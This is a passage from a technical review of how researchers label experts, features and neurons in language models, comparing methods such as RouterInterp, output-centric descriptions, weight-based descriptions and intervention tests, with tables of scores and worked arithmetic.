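| Expert | Label, shortened | What the examples shared | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Suffixes in names, brands and technical terms | Tokens after beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we" | 0.38 | not stated | not stated |
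| OLMoE, layer 11 | Second halves of common abbreviations | First letters of many words, file paths and web addresses | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Verbs of achievement and overcoming | Verbs of any kind in certain grammatical positions | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3, layer 24 | Connecting words in philosophical, legal or logical statements | Explanations and general truths on any subject | 0.30 | not stated | 0.2 |
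| ERNIE, layer 15 | Explanations after "this" or "that" | Explanations with any subject | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The label about abbreviations came from "i.e.", which appeared in 11 of the 20 examples. The expert was active on "i" and promoted "e". But it was also active on "An" before "swers", on "j" before "ungle" and on the drive letter at the start of a file path. The explainer's label did not cover these examples, and the scorer then rejected similar ones in the test.

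For the achievement-verb label, the explainer correctly identified that the highlighted words came before verbs. But a few examples contained vivid verbs such as "defeat", "dominate" and "prevail", so it limited the label to verbs of that kind. The scorer used this label and rejected "pull", "call" and "raise". Mentions of Murphy's Law and Socrates had a similar effect on the Qwen3 label.

These labels were too narrow because the explainer overfitted, treating a common or striking property of some examples as a requirement. This happened even though the labels only had to cover the top-activating examples, and an expert's ordinary tokens are likely to be more varied.

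These five cases can't show how common the mistake is, because Herbst and colleagues picked them for their low scores. Milder versions would be easy to miss, because a label that fits only six of the ten positives but has perfect precision still gets an F1 of 0.75.

### Labels with several parts

RouterInterp starts by observing that text contains far more narrow subjects and constructions than a layer has experts. Each expert must therefore handle several. These could be related, like anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated.

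Lasy and colleagues expect the topics one expert handles to be unrelated, which they call superposed specialisation. Their reasons are load balancing and interference. Anatomy and surgery often occur in the same sentence, so an expert that handled both would frequently have to process both at one token. Surgery and spice names rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives some support for feature-level specialisation in small artificial models, where experts that represented more features cleanly were generally used less on arbitrary inputs, but much more when those features were present.

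To write a label, RouterInterp works through four steps:

1. It estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature pushes the router towards the expert at each token.
2. It keeps the 45 features that push most strongly when the router selects the expert, compared with when it doesn't. Each feature can belong to only one expert.
3. For each feature, it collects texts where the feature is active and the router selected the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router did not.
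4. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 reads the texts for all 45 features, merges those that show the same pattern, and describes each distinct pattern that remains.

The estimate in the first step is

effect = z × (d · ∇m)

where z is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and m is the expert's routing margin, its score minus the score it has to beat. The gradient ∇m gives the change in the margin for a small change in the model's state. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and each unit raises the margin by 0.4. Its effect is 1.2. If the expert's margin is 0.5, removing the feature would lower it to about −0.7, and the router would select a different expert.

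For one expert in gpt-oss-20b, the resulting label lists bruises and other injuries, technical writing such as code and legal citations, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. No single phrase would cover all of these without also covering much other text.

The researchers tested labels on routed tokens in general, not only those with high impact scores. For each expert, they took 15 windows of text in which the router selected the expert for at least one token and 85 in which it never did. The scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated how well the marked tokens in each window matched the label on a scale from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counted as "yes". In a separate check, two people agreed with each other on 81 per cent of 150 examples, and people and the scorer agreed on 86 per cent.

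| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens most often routed to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A label from examples ranked by impact score | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Labels written from impact-ranked examples, as in Herbst and colleagues' method, did little better on OLMoE than answering "yes" every time. For 19 per cent of its experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero: the scorer did not correctly match any routed window. This is strong evidence that a label based on the examples where an expert has the most impact can fail on the rest of its tokens.

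Length alone doesn't explain the improvement from RouterInterp's long labels. A long label has more ways to match a text, but a label that only matched more text would lose precision. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's labels had an average precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, compared with 0.30 and 0.81 for labels written from ordinary routed passages ranked by router weight.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Those averages imply that the scorer wrongly accepted about 13 per cent of negatives with RouterInterp's labels and 33 per cent with the others. Balanced accuracy would then be nearly equal, at roughly 0.76 and 0.74, because RouterInterp's labels are more selective but miss more of the expert's tokens.

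### Why the two sets of scores can't be compared

Herbst and colleagues' labels mostly scored above 0.8 on OLMoE, yet labels made by the same method averaged 0.31 in the RouterInterp test. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Herbst and colleagues | RouterInterp |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | Top examples by impact score | Any window with a routed token |
| Negatives | Top examples for other experts | Windows without a routed token |
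| Share of positives | 50% | 15% |
| Scorer's instructions | Accept a rough fit | Require a specific match in context |

Part of the gap comes from the share of items that are positive. At the acceptance rates estimated above for RouterInterp's labels, F1 is about 0.54 when 15 per cent of the items are positive, and would be about 0.72 if half were.

The RouterInterp test also measures how well a label predicts when the router selects an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues wanted to describe what the expert does. "Closes LaTeX brackets" could correctly describe what an expert does and still poorly predict which tokens it receives. RouterInterp chooses its features for their effect on routing, so it has an advantage in a test of routing. Neither study scored RouterInterp's labels on examples with high impact scores, which would show whether the labels also describe an expert's strongest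 outputs.

RouterInterp's negative examples are windows with no tokens routed to a given OLMoE expert. Such windows are probably rare, so the negatives may also be unusual text, such as long runs of one symbol.

### How many roles does an expert have?

To estimate how many roles each expert has, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted when that expert was selected. They converted the features' labels into vectors, grouped the vectors into about 50 clusters of similar meaning, and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. The count should be one for an expert with a single role and close to 20 for an expert with 20 unrelated roles.

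The averages were 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. If the 20 features fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, the expected number would be

50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰] ≈ 16.6

So the experts are far from having one role each, but their features are more closely related than a random collection.

The researchers treat this as evidence for superposed specialisation, and it does count against a single narrow label for most experts in these layers. It is much weaker evidence about how many roles an expert has. An expert on medicine might have features for anatomy, drug names and journal citations, which could easily fall into three clusters. The count also depends on how finely one divides the labels. Chance alone would give a count of 8.8 with 10 clusters and 19.6 with 500.

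The comparison with chance assumes that the clusters are equally large, which is unlikely. If five of the 50 clusters contained half the features, the expected number would fall from 16.6 to about 13.4, and the experts would look much closer to random. Shuffling the real features among the experts and counting again would give a fairer baseline.

The result also depends on the rule that each feature can belong to only one expert. Two experts that share a subject have to divide its features between them, and other features fill the gaps in their lists. The count also gives every feature the same weight, so an expert that receives code 90 per cent of the time and 19 other things occasionally would seem to have very mixed roles.

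The features' labels are also based on top-activating examples. A feature labelled "diodes" may be active more weakly on many other technical terms, and another labelled "resistors" may be active mostly on those same terms. RouterInterp relies on the top-activating examples of 20 or 45 features instead of the expert's own. This is an improvement because features are usually simpler than experts, but all the doubts about labelling features still apply.

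### Experts with a clear theme

More recent work by Zhuo and colleagues found experts with much clearer themes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of all the selected experts in a layer. This makes it possible to divide each feature's activation among the experts, because the combined output is a sum:

f = b + Σ gⱼ (w · Eⱼ(x))

Here w is the list of weights that the autoencoder uses to calculate the feature, b is a constant, and gⱼEⱼ(x) is what expert j adds to the layer's output. If b is 0.5 and three experts contribute 4.0, 1.0 and −0.5, the activation is 5.0. The researchers ignore negative contributions, so the first expert's share is 80 per cent and the second's is 20 per cent.

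They averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and counted an expert as dominating a feature if its overall share was at least 20 per cent. In layer 30, 62 per cent of about a million features had exactly one dominating expert. The expert that contributed most to a feature at a given token supplied an average of 51 per cent of the positive total, although the highest router weight averaged 23 per cent.

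The language model GPT-5.5 then labelled up to 2,000 of the features each expert dominated. For four experts, the researchers measured how many of these labels matched the expert's apparent theme:

| Theme | Share of the expert's features | Share of features from other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
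| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.5 also gave each of the layer's 128 experts a short label and sorted them into 11 groups. Computing had 28 experts and mathematics had 20. Another 21 dealt with the form of text, such as punctuation and garbled characters. Within this one layer, then, some experts seem to fit the broad-domain account and others the token account.

The Java figure is impressive but unlikely to be typical, because the researchers chose these four experts as illustrations and named their themes after seeing the features. They derived each expert's label from the most frequent words in its feature labels, so a role that accounts for a tenth of the expert's features might not appear. Even so, one expert's label was "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", the sort of combination that Lasy and colleagues predict.

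The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the two methods measure different things. RouterInterp looks for whatever makes the router select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues look for the features to which the expert contributes most. Both could be right about the same expert. An invented one might look like this:

| Kind of text | Routed tokens | Average impact score | Share of tokens | Share of total impact |
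|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java code | 10,000 | 4.0 | 10% | 65% |
| Recipes | 5,000 | 1.0 | 5% | 8% |
| Everything else | 85,000 | 0.2 | 85% | 27% |

This expert's top-activating examples could all be Java code. The label "Java" would describe most of what the expert adds to the model's state, but only a tenth of the tokens it processes. The label would score high on a test based on top examples but fail one that drew its positives from all routed tokens.

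The number of experts per layer may also affect the results. Qwen3-30B-A3B has twice as many as OLMoE and four times as many as gpt-oss-20b. With more experts, each needs to cover fewer subjects, which would fit the higher label scores that Herbst and colleagues found for Qwen3. Running both methods on the same layer of one model would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

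### Similar states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick approach the question from the router's arithmetic. A router multiplies a token's state h by a table of weights P to get a score for every expert. The difference between the scores of two tokens is therefore P(hᵢ − hⱼ), and its length has a simple limit:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. If ‖P‖ is 2 and two tokens' states are 0.1 apart, their scores for any expert can differ by at most 0.2. Tokens with nearly identical states will therefore usually go to the same experts. The researchers prove a tighter version of this limit, based on the directions in which the states vary most.

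Tokens with similar router scores don't necessarily have similar states. A router with 64 experts reduces a state of thousands of numbers to 64 scores, so it has to ignore many differences between tokens. In five models, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that close states received close scores, while distant states could receive either similar or different ones. An expert may therefore receive unrelated tokens, with no common theme for a reader to find, because the router ignores whatever distinguishes them.

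Load balancing can add to this effect. Suppose each token's state is the sum of a part μ that all tokens share and a part that differs between them. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others', those experts would receive too many tokens. In a simplified model, the researchers prove that a balanced router must give μ nearly the same score for every expert, so μ has little effect on which experts are selected. When training batches are small, the shared part can be the subject of the batch, and the router then learns to ignore subjects.

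This argument does not rule out clear specialities. If a model gives all its texts about geometry similar states, its router can easily send them to the same experts. The researchers found that mathematical texts and general web texts had less similar states, and used less similar sets of experts, than texts from the same collection. The mathematics shows that an expert's label depends on how the model arranges its states, but that arrangement could still match human categories.

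Their experiments give more specific reasons for doubt. They took solutions that 60 language models had written for 30 competition mathematics problems, and compared the experts that these solutions used in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the routing. Two such sets overlapped by about 60 per cent, whether different language models had solved the same problem or one had solved different problems. The overlap was much higher when one language model had solved the same problem twice.

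So the way a solution is written seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does. Since all the problems were mathematical, this doesn't show that routing ignores subject matter. The 60 per cent overlap is hard to interpret by itself, because two random sets that each contained 80 per cent of the experts would overlap by 67 per cent.

In another experiment, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b while the model was reading them. The pattern of expert use changed once the model began to write its answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers increased the loss on prompts by less than 10 per cent, but did much more damage on generated answers. A search corpus normally consists of finished text that the model only reads, so the top examples from it could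 miss what these experts do when the model writes. The effect may be limited to some models, since the researchers did not find a comparable one in ERNIE.

### A standing committee of experts?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that routers rely on a few experts for every subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80 per cent of the domains and whose rank varied little. They call this group of experts a standing committee.

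The committees had two to five members. In a middle layer of OLMoE, two of the 64 experts received 30 per cent of the router's total weight. In a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5 per cent. Committee members were associated with words such as "which", "what", "the" and "in", while specialised terms went to varying experts. *What Gets Activated* (2026) describes a similar division, linking "driver" experts mainly to function words and "domain" experts to words such as "treaty" and "hypertension".

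If this is right, labels based on subject matter will fit only the less-used experts. But unless they specified otherwise, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, and the same token in a similar position is likely to go to the same experts. A committee could therefore be a group of experts that process the end of a question.

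Zhuo and colleagues' results for Qwen3 make this explanation more plausible. In layer 30, the three highest router weights at a single token add up to 54 per cent on average. In layer 46 of the same model, the standing committee had three members and received 51 per cent. The two studies calculate the weights slightly differently, but a committee of that size is roughly what one would expect if every question were routed the same way. Zhuo and colleagues found no small group of experts that contributed to everything across all the tokens in ordinary text. Wang, Xu and colleagues also report results for general web text, which are a better test of their claim than the exam questions.

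They also suppressed the committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to 12, 9 and 3 per cent for the three layers they highlight, mostly because the model often gave no answer. But they did not compare this with suppressing other experts, so the drop could be due to the amount of weight they removed, and it does not show that the committee has a general role.

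### Smaller experts and longer paths

Making experts smaller can simplify their labels. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied models with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers, where each expert is a single neuron. A neuron's output has a fixed direction, so one list of promoted words describes such an expert at every token.

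The researchers read the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promotes most. About 15 per cent of the experts had one clear theme, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after", and interventions on some of these changed the model's output in line with their labels. Another 8 per cent turned one kind of input into another, such as verb stems into endings. About 12 per cent promoted very common tokens and formatting fragments. The remaining 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic.

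Ternovtsii and Bilak's own count suggests that single-neuron experts are not monosemantic by construction, although the researchers describe them that way. An expert with one output direction can still promote unrelated words. If most single-neuron experts have mixed themes, one should not assume that a 1,024-neuron expert has a single theme. The models are small, with at most 84 million parameters, and larger ones may be able to separate more concepts. The researchers also judged each expert themselves, by reading ten words.

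Researchers can also label combinations of experts. OLMoE's router can choose about 4.4 billion different sets of eight experts from 64, so a set could be much more specific than any of its members. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) combines experts across layers. It defines a token's path as the sequence of highest-scoring experts for that token, one from each layer.

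A model with 24 layers and 16 experts in each has about 10²⁹ possible paths through its experts, but the tokens concentrated on a small fraction of them. Some paths mainly received punctuation, others people's names, and others verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". When the researchers restricted one model to 500 common paths early in its training, it did about as well on a set of tasks as an unrestricted version.

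Gu and colleagues illustrate these specialities with word clouds for selected paths, which show only the most frequent tokens. Paths also have an advantage over experts, because each additional layer divides the tokens into smaller groups, which tend to look more uniform even when the division is arbitrary. A fair test would compare real paths with equally large random groups of similar tokens, and would score the labels on all the tokens that follow each path.

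## What activates a component and what the component does

A label could fit every token that the router sends to an expert and still not describe what the expert does with them. The same is true of labels for neurons and features. The label "names of months" describes the inputs that activate a neuron, but readers easily take it to mean that the neuron helps the model write about months, which is a claim about outputs.

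### Same inputs, different effects

A neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights determine the vector that it then adds to the residual stream. Nothing in the arithmetic requires the two to concern the same concept. Take an invented neuron that is active on month names, with an activation of 8 at "March". Its top-activating examples would be almost the same with any of these output weights:

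| Output weights | Direct effect at "March" | Result of switching the neuron off |
|---|---|---|
| Promote numerals | Adds 2.4 to the logit of "14" | Fewer dates after month names |
| Suppress month names | Subtracts 2.4 from the logit of "March" | More repetitions such as "March March" |
| Point in a direction that only later layers use | None | Mistakes further ahead, such as a wrong verb tense |

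In the first case, the odds that "14" comes next rise by a factor of e^2.4 ≈ 11. In the second, the odds of another "March" fall by the same factor. "Names of months" describes the inputs in all three cases, but the neuron doesn't make month names more likely in any of them.

In real models, what activates a component can also differ from what the component does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B that is active on "on" and certain verbs. Its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

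Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the input and output directions of all 8,192 of their single-neuron experts. The average cosine similarity was 0.157, and none was above 0.8 or below −0.8, so these experts don't simply amplify whatever they detect. The low similarity doesn't prove that they turn one concept into another, because a model may use different directions for a word as input and for the same word as a prediction.

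### Descriptions drawn from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose top-activating examples suggested the label "bidding and offers within a competitive context". The tokens it promoted most were forms of "war", including the Russian "войны". Together, the examples and the promoted tokens suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social contexts, as in "bidding war" or "culture war".

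The researchers compared three sources of descriptions:

- **Top examples:** a language model describes what the feature's most activating texts have in common.
- **Logit lens:** the language model instead sees the 50 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most.
- **Token changes:** the researchers hold the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, then list the tokens whose logits change most.

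Each description underwent two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five.

For the output test, the researchers held the component at four artificial levels while the model continued prompts such as "I think that". They did the same with two random components. A language model then had to choose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

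The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, and the neurons come from the feed-forward layers of a Llama model.

| Source of description | Gemma-2 features, input | Gemma-2 features, output | Llama-3.1 features, input | Llama-3.1 features, output | Llama-3.1 neurons, input | Llama-3.1 neurons, output |
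|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Logit lens | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Token changes | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

The gap between the input and output tests is clearest for the neurons. Descriptions from their top examples passed the input test 86 per cent of the time but did barely better than guessing on the output test. The Llama features are an exception, because their top examples predicted the effect on outputs as well as the measured token changes did, and better than the logit lens.

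Input scores for neurons and features are not comparable. A sparse feature may have an activation of exactly zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a useless description would pass about half the time.

The three descriptions joined together scored at most two points lower on the input test than top examples alone, and their output scores were the best or nearly the best. This supports writing labels in two parts, such as "active on bidding and competition; promotes words for war".

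Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two descriptions of each of 100 features, one based on top examples and one on the logit lens. The two were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 per cent the logit lens description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. The researchers included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

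Output descriptions can also help find inputs that a search corpus lacks. The researchers took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and used their output descriptions and promoted tokens to write prompts for them. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream, but 9 per cent of those from feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token. The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some successes could be luck. A comparison with random tokens would show how many.

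A feature's effect on output matters more than what activates it for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding the feature's direction to its internal state. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match those that the logit lens lists for it. The output score measures how well the listed tokens match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept.

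The logit lens has limits too. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in early layers it often lists tokens like those that activated the feature, so it adds little. In late layers it comes closer to the feature's real effect. In the middle layers, neither top examples nor the logit lens reliably describes the effect. A list of tokens is also a poor way to describe some features, such as those that respond to position in the text.

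### Reading descriptions from the weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens method describes both what activates a feature and what the feature does, without searching a corpus. It works on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce the output of a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing the model's state. Each transcoder feature has an input direction and an output direction.

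The method multiplies the feature's input direction by each token's embedding, the vector with which the token enters the model. It keeps only tokens whose results are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, it keeps a token at 0.5 but not one at 0.3. It also adds tokens from earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one. It then runs each candidate token through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature. The method uses the logit lens to find the tokens the feature promotes, but has no equivalent check for them.

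The method produced validated descriptions for 59 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 33 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the other features probably depend on context, which a list of single tokens can't describe. Where the method worked, its descriptions were about as good as or better than those from top examples for producing new text that activated the feature. Descriptions from top examples were better at covering everything that activated it.

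Every method scored poorly on whether changing a feature moved the model's output in the direction its description implied. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since changing one feature has little effect when many contribute to a prediction. The low scores may therefore be due to the test as much as to the descriptions.

### Do well-scored labels identify a causal role?

Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first checked how well the labels described the text that activates the neurons, using 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test. Average sensitivity was 0.64 and average coverage was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

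The high scores have been attributed to OpenAI's small random sample, which rarely reveals that a label is too broad. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label also covers 2001, the test's excerpts will almost never mention 2001.

The second experiment tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replaces some neurons' activations with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

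Huang and colleagues used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered the labels of about 80,000 neurons. For each concept, they chose some neurons by their score on a matching label, some by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs, and some at random. They then measured how often the replacement produced the expected answer.

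On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as editing random ones. Number labels did better than chance, but still far worse than choosing neurons by their activations.

The success of the activation-based choice is just as informative, because that method also relies only on what activates a neuron. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. Evidence about what activates a neuron can therefore help locate a causal role when it covers inputs both with and without the concept. However, the method had the advantage of choosing neurons using the test inputs.

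The choice of single neurons may be part of the problem. A fifth of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons. The researchers found no task where changing one neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour, so a label could correctly describe a neuron's small contribution and still fail this test.

### Information that a model encodes but may not use

Some directions track a quantity closely but have almost no effect on it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identified directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that represent the entropy of its output, which is high when the model is uncertain about the next token. The researchers steered the model towards states that represented entropies from 0 to 0.93, but its actual output entropy moved by only 0.04 on chat text and 0.06 on web text. Steering along directions that represented surprise changed entropy much more, so the method could change it.

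*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly found that the features that responded most selectively did not have the largest causal effects. But a feature can contribute to the model's output even if suppressing it alone has little effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B linked to philosophy, statements about being an AI, and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholder text.

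Strict placeholder patterns appeared in 7 of 72 texts when the three features were suppressed. A control for the size of the change used random directions that distorted the model's state by the same amount, and the patterns appeared in only 6 of 2,400 texts. The three features apparently compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time would understate their role.

An intervention's effect also depends on its strength. From its top examples, one of these features seemed to represent statements such as "as an AI". When the researchers asked the model about its identity, 87.5 per cent of its answers contained such a statement. Adding the feature's direction at high strength reduced that figure to zero, although the examples might suggest it would rise. At half that strength, some answers took on a contemplative, philosophical voice instead. Both changes were very large, with the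 lower strength equal to roughly a third of the average length of the model's internal state and the higher to roughly two thirds. Only a minority of the answers at the lower strength were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, a similar switch to answers written as "we" produced coherent text.

### The trigger-and-target test for experts

Herbst and colleagues tested whether their labels for experts predict an effect on particular words. A language model used each label to write sentences containing a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers checked the sentences by hand.

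They tested ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, with 20 sentences per expert. For each sentence, they ranked all 64 experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, an estimate of how much each one adds to the target's logit:

attribution = s (v · u)

Here v is the expert's weighted output, u is the target's column in the unembedding matrix, and s is the model's final rescaling, which the method treats as fixed. If v · u is 3 and s is 0.4, the expert adds about 1.2 to the target's logit.

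In most cases, the expert ranked first or at least among the top eight. Ranking first is much stronger evidence that the label identified the expert's role. OLMoE selects only eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution ranks in the top eight.

As a control, the researchers tested the same experts on sentences written for other experts. In about 80 per cent of these, the router did not select the expert at all. The evidence of specialisation is the contrast with the matched sentences, where the router consistently selected the expert. The 80 per cent figure is not strong evidence on its own, because the router leaves an average expert unselected for 87.5 per cent of tokens anyway.

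The test is also not fully independent of the labels. The explainer had access to the tokens the logit lens listed for each expert when it wrote the labels, and direct logit attribution is a closely related calculation. The new sentences show that the labels apply beyond the original snippets, but not that the expert is necessary for predicting the target.

Ablation, which removes the expert's output and runs the rest of the model again, would test this more directly. Attribution counts only what the expert contributes straight to the logits, while later layers may also respond to its output. These invented cases have the same attribution:

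| Later layers | Attribution to "room" | Fall in the logit of "room" after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Do not respond to the expert's output | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Make up for its absence | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Build on it | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The difference is likely to matter most for the layer 4 experts, which have eleven layers after them. Attribution to a single word can also mislead because probabilities depend on differences between logits. If an expert adds 1.2 to the logit of every token, "room" becomes no more likely. Ablation would show this. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking expert labels with ablations and unfamiliar kinds of text.

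### Interventions on very small experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak intervened on experts, but in much smaller models. They labelled each single-neuron expert by the words its output promotes, so their interventions test those labels rather than labels based on top-activating tokens.

They first removed the most heavily weighted expert in a layer. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert reduced the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. They also prevented the router from selecting particular experts, and measured the probability of words that matched each expert's label:

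| Label of the blocked expert | Change in probability of matching words |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Places | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Connecting words such as "moreover" | −0.4% |

The first two results support the labels. The last two don't refute the labels, because the router rarely selected those experts for the test prompts, so blocking them changed almost nothing. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control because the models use at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts for a token, so a random one would rarely have been in use. Blocking a different expert that the router had selected would be a fairer comparison.

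Replacing the place expert's output vector reduced the probability of place words by 45.8 per cent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. This is good evidence that the output vector matters, since the intervention doesn't change the expert's input weights.

Steering the router towards the time expert had the largest effect. Across 44 prompts, it raised the probability of time words by a median of 321 per cent, with increases on 98 per cent of the prompts. But this intervention changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so some of the effect may come from other experts. An expert with a thousand neurons could be much harder to control with one label.

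### Networks with misleading examples

Two studies of image classifiers found that researchers can change a network's top-activating examples while largely preserving its behaviour. This suggests that the behaviour does not determine the examples.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, further trained a classifier so that different photographs became the top examples for the channels in a layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In one version, goldfish appeared among the top examples for many channels whose top examples had previously shown something else. The synthetic images that best activated the channels hardly changed, so two common ways of finding what most activates a channel gave conflicting results.

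The alteration did change the channels. The rank correlation between a channel's activations before and after the alteration averaged about 0.5, compared with 0.97 after ordinary further training. The new top examples were therefore genuine, but they were a poor guide to each channel's other activations and to its role in the network.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the synthetic images showed arbitrary patterns, including the Mona Lisa. In one network, accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also tested an unaltered network. Through about the first two thirds of its layers, the activations from a synthetic image for a class such as "cat" were no more similar to those from real cats than the activations from photographs of unrelated things were.

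They also prove that one can infer little about the rest of a function from its extremes. Suppose a unit's lowest possible activation is 0 and its highest is 10, and a researcher knows which inputs produce them. If the researcher guesses 5 for every other input, no guess will be off by more than 5. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no method that uses only the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because very different functions can share the same extremes.

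This result concerns guarantees rather than typical networks. People in Borowski and colleagues' experiments learned to predict strong activations from top photographs, so real units are usually more regular than the worst case. The alterations are a greater concern for an auditor examining a network supplied by someone with a reason to mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore ideas about a network, but not to confirm them.

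### Why input examples are still useful

Collecting top-activating examples takes much less compute than running interventions because one pass through a search corpus records every component at once. OpenAI's search covered 3.8 million tokens for 307,200 neurons. Removing each neuron separately on 100 excerpts of 64 tokens would mean processing about 2 billion tokens, roughly 500 times as many. The logit lens takes even less compute, but it doesn't show when the component is active.

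The examples also suggest what to test. Huang and colleagues, despite their results, accept that labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses. Herbst and colleagues could write trigger sentences only because they already had an idea of what each expert responded to. Without such an idea, a researcher would have to search every possible prompt and every token in the vocabulary for an effect.

A component's effect also depends on the text in which it is measured. *From Input to Output* measures what a feature changes in texts where it is already active, to learn what it does there. Artificially activating the "war" feature in a recipe might produce words about battles, but it would not reveal that the feature normally helps with phrases like "bidding war". Removing a component where it is inactive reveals nothing, as Ternovtsii and Bilak's number expert shows. To find prompts on which such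 an expert has an effect, a researcher first needs to know which tokens the router sends to it.
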